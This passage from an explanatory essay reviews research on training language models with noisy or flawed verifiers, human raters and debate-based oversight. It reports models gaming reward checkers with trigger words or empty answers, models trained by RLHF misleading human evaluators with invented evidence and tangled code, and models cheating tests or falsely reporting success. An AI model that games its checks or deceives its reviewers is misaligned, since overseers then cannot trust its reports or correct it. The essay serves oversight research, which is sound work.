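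where α is the learning rate. One factor of b(1 − b) is there because GRPO learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones and needs both. The other is there because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's underlying scores change.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, the share of bad answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall. If J is below zero, the share rises towards one.

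### Rate, not fate

Rad and colleagues call the first of these outcomes "rate, not fate" because, when J is positive, noise changes how quickly the model reaches the right answers but not whether it reaches them. They estimate that training with a checker whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

Their equation gives a twofold slowdown when half the answers are wrong, and the slowdown grows as the model improves. With a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, going from 50% wrong answers to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect checker, and going from 50% to 1% takes about 4.9 times as long. With a perfect checker, σ becomes small once nearly all the answers are right, which magnifies the few remaining differences. A checker that keeps rejecting right answers keeps σ large, so those differences are magnified less.

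The prediction also assumes that training continues indefinitely in small steps, that nothing holds the model close to its starting point, and that the errors are random. The model must also get the question right occasionally. If b is exactly 1, the model never produces a right answer to reinforce, so training with even a perfect checker can't improve its answers.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly altered the verdicts of the test suites. They trained on 10,239 problems and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems.

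| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. This may be partly because a worsening model writes longer answers, and the training software gives zero reward to any answer it cuts off, which adds false negatives.

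The experiment doesn't show that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, by which point the noisier checkers had produced much smaller gains. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where accuracy would end up with more training.

### When false positives cost more

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ only in the type of error. Training with many false negatives reached 16.0%, and training with many false positives reached 14.6%. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to how fast the last errors disappear, but under their formula for that stage, the checker with no false negatives should do better, and it did worse.

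Their main equation offers a better explanation. At the start, about 87% of the model's answers are wrong. A checker with a TPR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0 rarely gives a reward, but it rewards only right answers, and J/σ is about 1.56. A checker with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.7 gives most of its rewards to wrong answers, and J/σ is about 0.68. Those values assume very large groups. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, the difference is smaller (about 0.75 against 0.60) but in the same direction.

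The equation also implies that on easy questions, where more than half the answers are right, false negatives do more damage than false positives at the same J. The reverse should hold on questions that the model usually gets wrong, which are probably common among the hard cases that a cascade sends to its final arbiter.

The direct evidence comes from a single pair of settings with one small model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, but they point out that their design can't separate the effects of the two error types. Each error applied to a whole group of answers at once, so a false-positive error on its own made every reward in the group 1, and a false-negative error on its own made every reward 0. In both cases, GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

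### Where flips do less damage than the theory predicts

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems while flipping the rewards for a random share of the questions. When they flipped 40%, which gives a J of 0.2, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%. With clean rewards, the peak was 75.85%. The noisy run kept about 95% of the improvement, whereas the Python experiment kept at most 40% of it at a J of 0.3. Training failed when they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions.

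The 40% result may reflect what Qwen2.5-7B had already learned more than how well training copes with wrong labels. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the same model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers. Its score still peaked at 70.21%, before its answers grew so long that it ran out of space to finish them. The model apparently needed little information about which answers were right to improve on this test.

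Results with entirely random rewards suggest the same thing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards improved a mathematics version of the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The theory predicts no improvement when J is zero, as it is for random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* reports that methods using noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 fail to transfer to Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models.

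Qwen's original training data may have included the MATH-500 problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, when researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers think that GRPO's limit on the size of each update (clipping) reinforces habits the model already has, or that strong models improve under random rewards for some other reason. The question is still open, but a gain on MATH-500 by a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence that noisy labels are harmless.

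### Where flips do more damage

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the experiment by Lv and colleagues, where its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero with rewards flipped on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, twice its value in Qwen's successful run, so the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse. But the theory describes only the average update. Llama was much weaker than Qwen even with clean rewards, and a model that produces few right answers gets little useful signal while the flips keep rewarding its wrong ones. A run of bad updates could plausibly ruin such a model before later updates average them out. Lv and colleagues also used PPO, an older method that doesn't compare answers within a group, so the GRPO equation is only an approximate guide.

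The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect single answers or a whole group. Plesner and colleagues trained two models on short Python problems, each with three tests, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. Reversing all the verdicts in 10% of groups lowered the best score by less than one point for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Reversing the same share of verdicts on individual answers or tests lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most comparisons between types of noise used only one or two runs per setting.

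A reversed group is fairly harmless because it changes the sign of every advantage but not the size. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so it still has the correct sign when f is below 0.5. If all the answers in a group are right, reversing the labels has no effect because the rewards are still equal.

Errors on individual answers create differences in reward between answers that are equally right. Plesner and colleagues used groups of 16. If all 16 answers are right and the checker wrongly rejects each with probability 10%, then 81% of groups contain at least one wrongly rejected answer. When exactly one is rejected, dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of nearly −4. As a model improves and more of its groups are entirely right, a growing share of its updates therefore penalizes right answers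 only because of the checker's errors.

Lv and colleagues expected the opposite. They thought errors on individual answers would only slow training down, so they flipped the labels for whole questions instead. The disagreement may be because their method did not use group normalisation, which can magnify a single error.

Plesner and colleagues repeated the whole-group experiment on Qwen3 8B at higher flip rates, with three to six runs each. Late in training, the flips lowered performance by 0.6 points at a 20% rate, 2.0 at 30% and 8.4 at 40%. The interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible even at that rate. The noise didn't affect the quarter-point penalty for failing to put code in the required format, so the model could learn the format however unreliable the tests were.

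### Budgets and KL penalties

The claim that random label errors affect "rate, not fate" holds only in the long run, which a developer with a fixed budget never reaches. If training stops after two passes through the data, slower learning leaves the model less accurate.

A KL penalty, commonly used in RLHF to discourage the model from moving too far from its starting point, can make the loss permanent. Rad and colleagues show that the model then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. Noise weakens only the reward's pull, so the model settles closer to where it started.

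Suppose a model starts with 50% wrong answers, and the penalty is just strong enough that training with a perfect checker settles at 10%. If the checker's TPR is 0.75 and its FPR is 0.25, training settles at about 22% wrong answers, according to their equation. More training doesn't help, because the model has already settled. A developer could weaken the penalty, but it usually keeps the model from drifting into strange behaviour.

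The same thing happens with flipped preferences. With a KL penalty of weight 1, a model that starts out equally likely to give answer A or answer B ends up with log-odds equal to the learned reward gap. The clean gap of 2.20 makes it choose A 90% of the time, and the noisy gap of 1.52 makes it choose A only 82% of the time. The model still favors A, but it gives the worse answer almost twice as often. Developers who know the error rate η can correct the loss for it, but few have measured it for their final judge.

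Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a fixed budget and a KL penalty in which random label flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The experiment omitted clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points, so part of the loss may come from the training method.

### What carries over to a human arbiter

The algebra applies to people as well as to programs, because it depends only on how often an arbiter errs and on the errors being random. In the experiments with random flips of right-or-wrong verdicts, researchers altered the output of an answer key or a test suite, so applying the effect sizes they measured to human verdicts is an inference. HelpSteer3 comes closer, since its reward models learned from human ratings, but the researchers varied the accuracy of the reward model, not of the people.

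Errors in human labels also last longer than the errors in these experiments. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a mistake in one pass could cancel out in the next. When an engineer marks a faulty function as correct in a dataset, the mistake stays the same in every pass. Training on wrong reference answers may be a closer comparison. Bridgewater (2026) summarises research in which such answers lowered test accuracy by more than 9%, but they came from the model's own mistakes, so the errors were systematic rather than random.

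People also probably make errors at different rates on different questions. Suppose that 90% of people would prefer the better answer to a hard medical question, but tired raters flip 25% of the labels. The observed preference is 70%, and the learned gap is 0.85. On an easy question about tone, 80% prefer the better answer and raters flip only 5% of the labels, which gives an observed preference of 77% and a gap of 1.21. The better answer still ranks higher in each pair, but the reward model learns a larger gap for the weaker preference, and no single value of η can describe or correct this.

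Human reviewers giving right-or-wrong verdicts may well be accurate enough for training to improve a model on average. The volunteers in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, for instance, had a J between 0.37 and 0.62. If their errors were random, a model trained on their verdicts should improve, though slowly. But the equation for bad answers applies to each question separately. A reviewer with a J of 0.6 overall could still have a negative J on one kind of question, and the model would learn to answer those questions wrongly.

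## What happens when a model can learn to trigger the arbiter's mistakes

If an arbiter's errors are random, their rate stays the same however the model's answers change, but the rate of systematic errors depends on how often the model produces whatever triggers them. Training can change how often the model does this, so an error rate measured before training may be a poor guide to the rate during training.

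Suppose the engineer who trusts well-commented code accepts every right function, and also every wrong function that has thorough comments. If 5% of the model's wrong functions have such comments at first, the engineer's FPR is 5% and J is 0.95, which looks excellent. On a problem that the model never solves, only functions with thorough comments earn a reward, so training makes such comments more common. With a KL penalty of weight 0.2, the odds that a function has them eventually rise by a factor of e^(1/0.2), or about 148, which raises their share from 5% to 89%. The engineer's FPR on this problem also rises to 89%, though the engineer judges code exactly as before.

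Random false positives also reward wrong answers, but those answers have nothing in common, so the updates largely cancel out. When every wrong answer the arbiter accepts involves comments, the updates add up.

### Injected errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check the answer exactly. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. At each step, the model answered 64 new questions four times each. Before training, both models were right about 20% of the time.

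In each run, the researchers gave the checker one kind of error. Some errors were random. Others made it reject correct answers that used a common mathematical format or were in English. Still others made it accept wrong answers that were close to the correct one or contained a particular word. The researchers still had the exact answers, so they could track the model's true accuracy and the checker's error rates throughout training.

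They distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker makes almost no errors. It is delayed if true accuracy lags behind the ideal run but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops well short of that level, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Checker's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
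|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

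When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so GRPO had few differences to learn from and accuracy stopped rising. The "Certainly" trigger also led to a plateau. The model opened with that word and then did the sum much as before. The "Python" trigger made accuracy collapse, because the model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output.

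The systematic false negatives did much less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. The checker that rejected English answers had a false negative rate close to 100% at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved at the arithmetic. If an arbiter rejects every answer on some topic, the model can't avoid the false negatives and learns nothing useful about that topic.

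A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better result either. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, but not both. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start than the original, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because accepting errors on only one side teaches a model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

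### Which triggers a model learns

To find out why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 more times. Each time, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They had already measured two properties of each phrase in the untrained model's answers. One was how often it appeared. The other was its conditional advantage, which shows whether answers containing the phrase tend to be better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question:

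C(t) = the average of A\*(y) over all answers y that contain the phrase t,

where A\*(y) is the advantage that GRPO would give the answer if the checker made no mistakes. Four of the phrases show how the two properties combine.

| Phrase that the checker accepts | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
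| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tends to appear in correct working. "Add the first", for example, describes a step in the sum. Training makes both the working and the phrase more common, until nearly every answer contains the phrase and learning stalls.

"Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but they led to very different results. Answers containing "let me verify" were rare and usually wrong. Right answers without the phrase also earned a reward and replaced those with it, so the checker's mistake became irrelevant. "Reason step by" was about twice as common. It comes from the prompt's instructions, which the model learned to repeat endlessly instead of answering.

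About four-fifths of the untrained model's answers were wrong, so the checker that accepted "reason step by" had an initial false positive rate of at most about 16%, and therefore a J of at least 0.84. Random false positives at a rate of 50%, which give a J of 0.5, still left OLMo at 87.4%.

The same flaw can be harmless to one model and disastrous for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never learned that the checker would accept it. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, even the base models stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost normally. A human arbiter who falls for a trick only some of the time may be harder to exploit for the same reason, though this is an inference.

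Occasional correct verdicts also helped. Using the exact checker at every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. Developers who monitor only the faulty checker would therefore see an FPR near 100% even in a run that was going well.

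These triggers are artificial, and the task is simple. The same outcomes appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, so they are less likely to be specific to small models.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in the verdicts of a real test suite. The suite comes from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Of the programs that passed the original tests before training, 15.3% failed the extra ones. These errors are systematic, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

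Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems in two groups of five runs, with 400 steps per run. Rewards were based on the original tests in one group and the extra tests in the other. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests than with the extra ones. But on 292 other problems, all scored with the extra tests, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap below 1.5 points as harmless. The leaky tests left the models hardly any worse, but a developer watching only the training reward would have overestimated them.

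The leak probably did so little harm because there was no single trick to learn. The word "Certainly" earns a reward on every arithmetic question, but a program that mishandles an empty list passes only when the tests don't include one. On the problem where the most genuinely wrong programs passed, all 55 of them were different. A search for signs of deliberate test-gaming found none.

Training also put little pressure on the model to abandon correct programs. A correct program and a wrong one that passes earn the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favour either. When every passing program in a group is wrong, GRPO favours only wrong programs, but this happened in just about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled the untrained models and found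 that they already made most of the same characteristic mistakes.

The extra tests overstated how many wrong programs had been rewarded. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed these tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the others failed because the tests were faulty or used invalid inputs, so this stricter arbiter also made mistakes.

The result is good evidence that systematic errors are not always exploitable. It is weaker evidence about larger models, which might find patterns across problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model misses. Zhang ran two other small models for 800 steps and again saw no growth in the leak, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a modest rise.

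### Model judges that stopped working

A language model that judges answers may have weaknesses that can be exploited on any question, which makes it more like the checker that accepts "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which phrases that typically open a piece of reasoning could fool the judge. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned within about 170 steps to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

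A stronger judge does not necessarily solve the problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the "gold" judge, which the researchers used to measure true quality. In a layered system, that judge would be the final arbiter, and it would score the deception as progress.

A judge's error rate can also change even if nobody trains a model against it. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge working without an answer key accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models but 83% from stronger ones. A developer who measured this judge's false positive rate on an older, weaker model would badly underestimate the rate for a newer, stronger one.

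### Human evaluators after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model can make people worse judges of its answers. The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, are now very old.

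For the reading task, the researchers used a reward model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

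They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved (FPR), before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
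|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly any more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

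Evaluators' comments suggest how they were misled. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading it. Its wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the original model's typically failed the first.

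Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which depended only on whether the answer was right, and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and the evaluators' false positive rate rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage.

The reading task probably exaggerates the effect. During training, the model received the question and the two options but not the passage, so it had limited ability to find the right answer and plenty of room to get better at arguing for a guess. The programming model, by contrast, had all the information it needed.

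None of these evaluators supplied the training reward. The models learned to exploit an imitation of human judgment, and the same tricks worked on people they had never encountered. A model trained directly on one person's verdicts could learn that person's weaknesses even more precisely, but this is an inference.

### Mistakes that reviewers are unlikely to catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) apply the same reasoning to a task with no answer key. Several proposals would have AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The agents would help assess whether the next, more capable model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage them.

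They start from research tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about real-world behaviour. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so it discourages only the mistakes they notice. The remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated where review is weakest.

Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Reviewers then catch 80 of the 100 mistakes. If training removes nine-tenths of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, 28 remain, and reviewers catch only 41% of them. But they miss about 16, down from 20. Removing only obvious mistakes lowers the share that reviewers catch without increasing the number they miss. For that number to rise, training must also produce new subtle mistakes. If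 it doubled the subtle mistakes to 40, reviewers would miss about 32.

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to trigger the arbiter's mistakes. They calculated the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't just a result of the easy mistakes disappearing. The model's wrong answers to the same questions had become more convincing.

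For research itself, Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment. They note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These cases show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard, but people caught the misleading work in these cases. Counting the mistakes that reviewers miss would require a better judge than the reviewers.

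Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, although he thinks some kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues attribute science's record largely to repeated testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible ether, until later experiments and a new theory changed their minds. An overoptimistic safety assessment might lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before any later experiment exposed the mistake.

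The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the work people can test before deployment. Carlsmith's optimism seems reasonable when an agent's claim predicts the result of an experiment that people can safely run. But the record of normal science is much less reassuring when the reviewer's approval is both the training signal and the only check, because few human scientists have had their work optimised so directly for approval.

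### Knowing where the arbiter is unreliable

More labels from the same arbiter might seem to be a remedy. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a theoretical working paper, gives a lower bound on how well any method can learn when the feedback is biased on a share α of the questions. Imagine two possible worlds that differ only on those questions, where the better answer is A in one world and B in the other. A learner sees n random questions, can request a label on each, and must then decide how to answer. Acting on the wrong world costs γ in expected reward. The labels on the biased questions depart from an even split by ε. According to Gaikwad, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is no less than

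(γ / 4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε).

If 5% of questions are biased and ε is 0.1 (a 60–40 split), the bound is about 17% of γ after 100 questions and 0.4% after 1,000. Under this formula, it seems a learner could overcome the bias by collecting enough labels.

But under the paper's own definition of bias, no number of labels can show which of the two worlds is real. In the first world, A is the better answer, and people choose it 60% of the time. In the second, B is the better answer, but people choose it only 40% of the time, so they still choose A 60% of the time. The labels therefore look the same in both worlds. The proof instead compares a world in which people choose A 60% of the time with one in which they choose it 40% of the time.

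Gaikwad also argues that if a flag marks the biased questions, the learner can solve the problem by taking a majority vote of the labels on them. Under the same definition, this fails too, because the majority label is A in both worlds.

The flag does help if the labels on those questions are merely poor, so that people choose the better answer 60% of the time in both worlds. With the values above, a majority vote needs about 130 labels on flagged questions to be right 99% of the time. The developer would have to look through about 2,600 questions to find 130 flagged ones, but only those 130 need labels. Without the flag, a developer who pooled the labels on all questions would need about 54,000 labels for the same reliability, because 95% of them would contain no information about the biased questions.

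If the labels lean towards the wrong answer, the developer needs another source of information. In Gaikwad's model, a single correct answer to a biased question would settle which world is real. The developer can use the flag to find a biased question, whereas checking at random would take 20 attempts on average. Knowing where the arbiter is unreliable is therefore more useful than extra labels of the same kind, as long as the developer uses that knowledge to bring in a better judge.

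Before training, Zhang took 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran the original tests and the extra tests on them. How often a problem's programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones closely predicted which problems would later reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the rewarded programs that fail the extra tests. Running the original tests on more programs could not have identified these problems, because finding them required comparing the results with those of different tests.

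Zhang's map stayed accurate because the model did not learn to exploit the leaks. In the arithmetic runs, the share of answers the checker misjudged changed within 50 steps, so a developer whose model might be learning a trigger would have to keep checking its latest outputs.

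## Debate when the judge makes mistakes

In ordinary training, a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes with no one arguing the other side. Debate rewards a second model for showing the judge what is wrong with the first model's answer.

### How debate training works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model debater, Alice, that writes a large change to a program, while another debater, Bob, looks for faults in it. Bob claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob disputes only the step in which the function calls a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. The human judge only has to check which version is installed.

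The judge's verdict sets both debaters' rewards, and Bob gains what Alice loses. If Alice's change is faulty, Bob can earn a reward by leading the judge to the fault, so training should push Alice to propose changes without faults. The method succeeds if Alice answers almost every question correctly once neither debater can do better by changing strategy.

### Where the human's correctness comes in

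The theory starts from an evaluation that would take too much work to run. It splits a complex claim into subclaims and keeps splitting those until a person can judge each one directly. A program then combines the person's judgments, level by level, into a verdict on the original claim. If every claim splits into ten, six levels of splitting leave the person with a million subclaims to judge.

In debate, the debaters pursue one disputed subclaim at each level, so the human judge answers only the question at the end of that path. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript, an amount that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. This saves a lot of human time, but a verdict can then depend on a single human answer.

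This theory represents the human as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer in one step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct answer to a question at the bottom of the tree (a leaf) as whatever the oracle returns, and Alice wins if her answer matches it. The proofs therefore show that a debate reaches the same conclusion as the full evaluation would with the same human. If the human's mistakes would make the full evaluation wrong, a perfect debate reaches the same wrong conclusion.

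In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) makes explicit the assumption that the full evaluation is safe with the answers people actually give, including their systematic errors, and calls this "a lot to ask". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a plan from AISI for arguing that a debate-trained system is safe, relies on the same assumption. It requires human input that rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people answer in debates. The plan is limited to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, partly because Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect people to be less systematically biased about those.

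### How much damage one wrong answer does

Suppose Alice's argument is correct and rests on 20 claims, all of which must hold. The human has a 1% chance of misjudging each claim, independently of the others, so the chance that the human would misjudge at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If Bob challenged a claim at random, Alice would lose 1% of the time, but if training has taught him which claims the human tends to misjudge, he can challenge one whenever the argument contains one, and Alice loses about 18% of the time.

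A dishonest Alice can also steer. Suppose she needs the human to accept one false claim and can choose among 100 versions of it, each with an independent 1% chance of fooling the human. There is a 63% chance that at least one version would work. If Alice picks one that does, the human will rule in her favour even if Bob attacks it.

Other arguments are less sensitive to the human judge's mistakes. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. If 66 of 99 papers do, the human would have to misjudge 17 of them to reverse the conclusion, but if only 50 do, one misjudged paper is enough.

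Their protocol measures this fragility with a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-answer gets a weight, so that any set of sub-answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. When 20 claims must all hold, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 20. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, a weight of 1/17 for each supporting paper is enough, so ρ is about 3.9.

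Alice loses immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, his chance of picking a subclaim that she has answered wrongly is at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a ρ of 3.9, that is about 1 in 59. A few hundred debates would therefore almost certainly catch her, while the full evaluation would require 970,299 questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

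The limit on ρ protects the verdict from scattered human errors. If every true claim in this three-level tree has 66 true subclaims out of 99, random errors on 1% of the leaves will almost never change the full evaluation's conclusion. But 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 errors in the worst places, only 0.5% of the leaves, will change it. Whether an average error rate of 1% changes the conclusion can therefore depend on where the errors fall.

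### Letting the challenger overwrite answers

Irving's proposal replaces the infallible human with one who has a probability of at most ε of wrongly answering a question drawn at random from a distribution μ. Nobody knows which questions the human gets wrong.

An extra rule then lets Bob mark a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the distribution. Whenever the evaluation consults the human on a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer. Irving writes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives changes to any ε-fraction of the answers.

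For example, suppose a false claim would win only because of the human's mistakes. Bob can mark the questions the human gets wrong and supply the right answers. The mistakes fit within his allowance, so he wins.

But Bob can also overwrite right answers, so he can defeat a true claim when the argument for it is fragile. An argument for a true claim may need a margin of 2ε, because the human may be wrong on one set of questions while Bob overwrites the answers to another.

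In the three-level example, suppose μ gives equal weight to all 970,299 leaf questions and the human answers them correctly. With an ε of 0.5%, Bob can overwrite 4,851 answers, just short of the 4,913 he needs, so Alice wins. With an ε of 1%, he can overwrite 9,702 and she loses. The 20-claim argument loses once ε is large enough for Bob to overwrite the answer to one of its claims.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters could find and describe only some of the possible sets of questions. Irving expects, though not confidently, that something meaningful still holds for them.

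### Which questions the error rate covers

There are at least two natural choices for the distribution μ. It could be the distribution of questions that people ordinarily answer, or of those that trained debaters put to the human at the end of their debates.

The human's error rate on ordinary questions may differ enormously from their error rate on the questions that end debates. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, most of them about subtle statistical fallacies. If the debaters learn to end every dispute on such a question, the human could be wrong in nearly every debate while still meeting the 1% limit on ordinary questions. The rule gives little protection here, since Bob's allowance covers these rare questions only if he can identify them.

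Measuring ε on the debaters' own questions avoids this mismatch. Developers may not know the ordinary distribution, but they can collect the debaters' questions by running the trained debaters. These questions change as the debaters learn, though, so an error rate measured early in training could be out of date by the end, like the false positive rates in the arithmetic experiments. Whichever distribution developers choose, they are still assuming that people are wrong on at most ε of it.

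Bob's set of marked questions is also impractical to write down, because a list covering every possible question would be far too long for a debate. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead, in a variant of an existing technique called cross-examination. The debate starts with the claim, and the developer then saves Bob's state. This copy, called Cliff, can say whether to reject the human's answer to any question. The developer resets Cliff after each query so that his decisions can't depend on earlier ones.

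Next, the developer draws random questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many. Alice and Bob then debate as usual, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects. Since both debaters come after Cliff, they can know what he will do.

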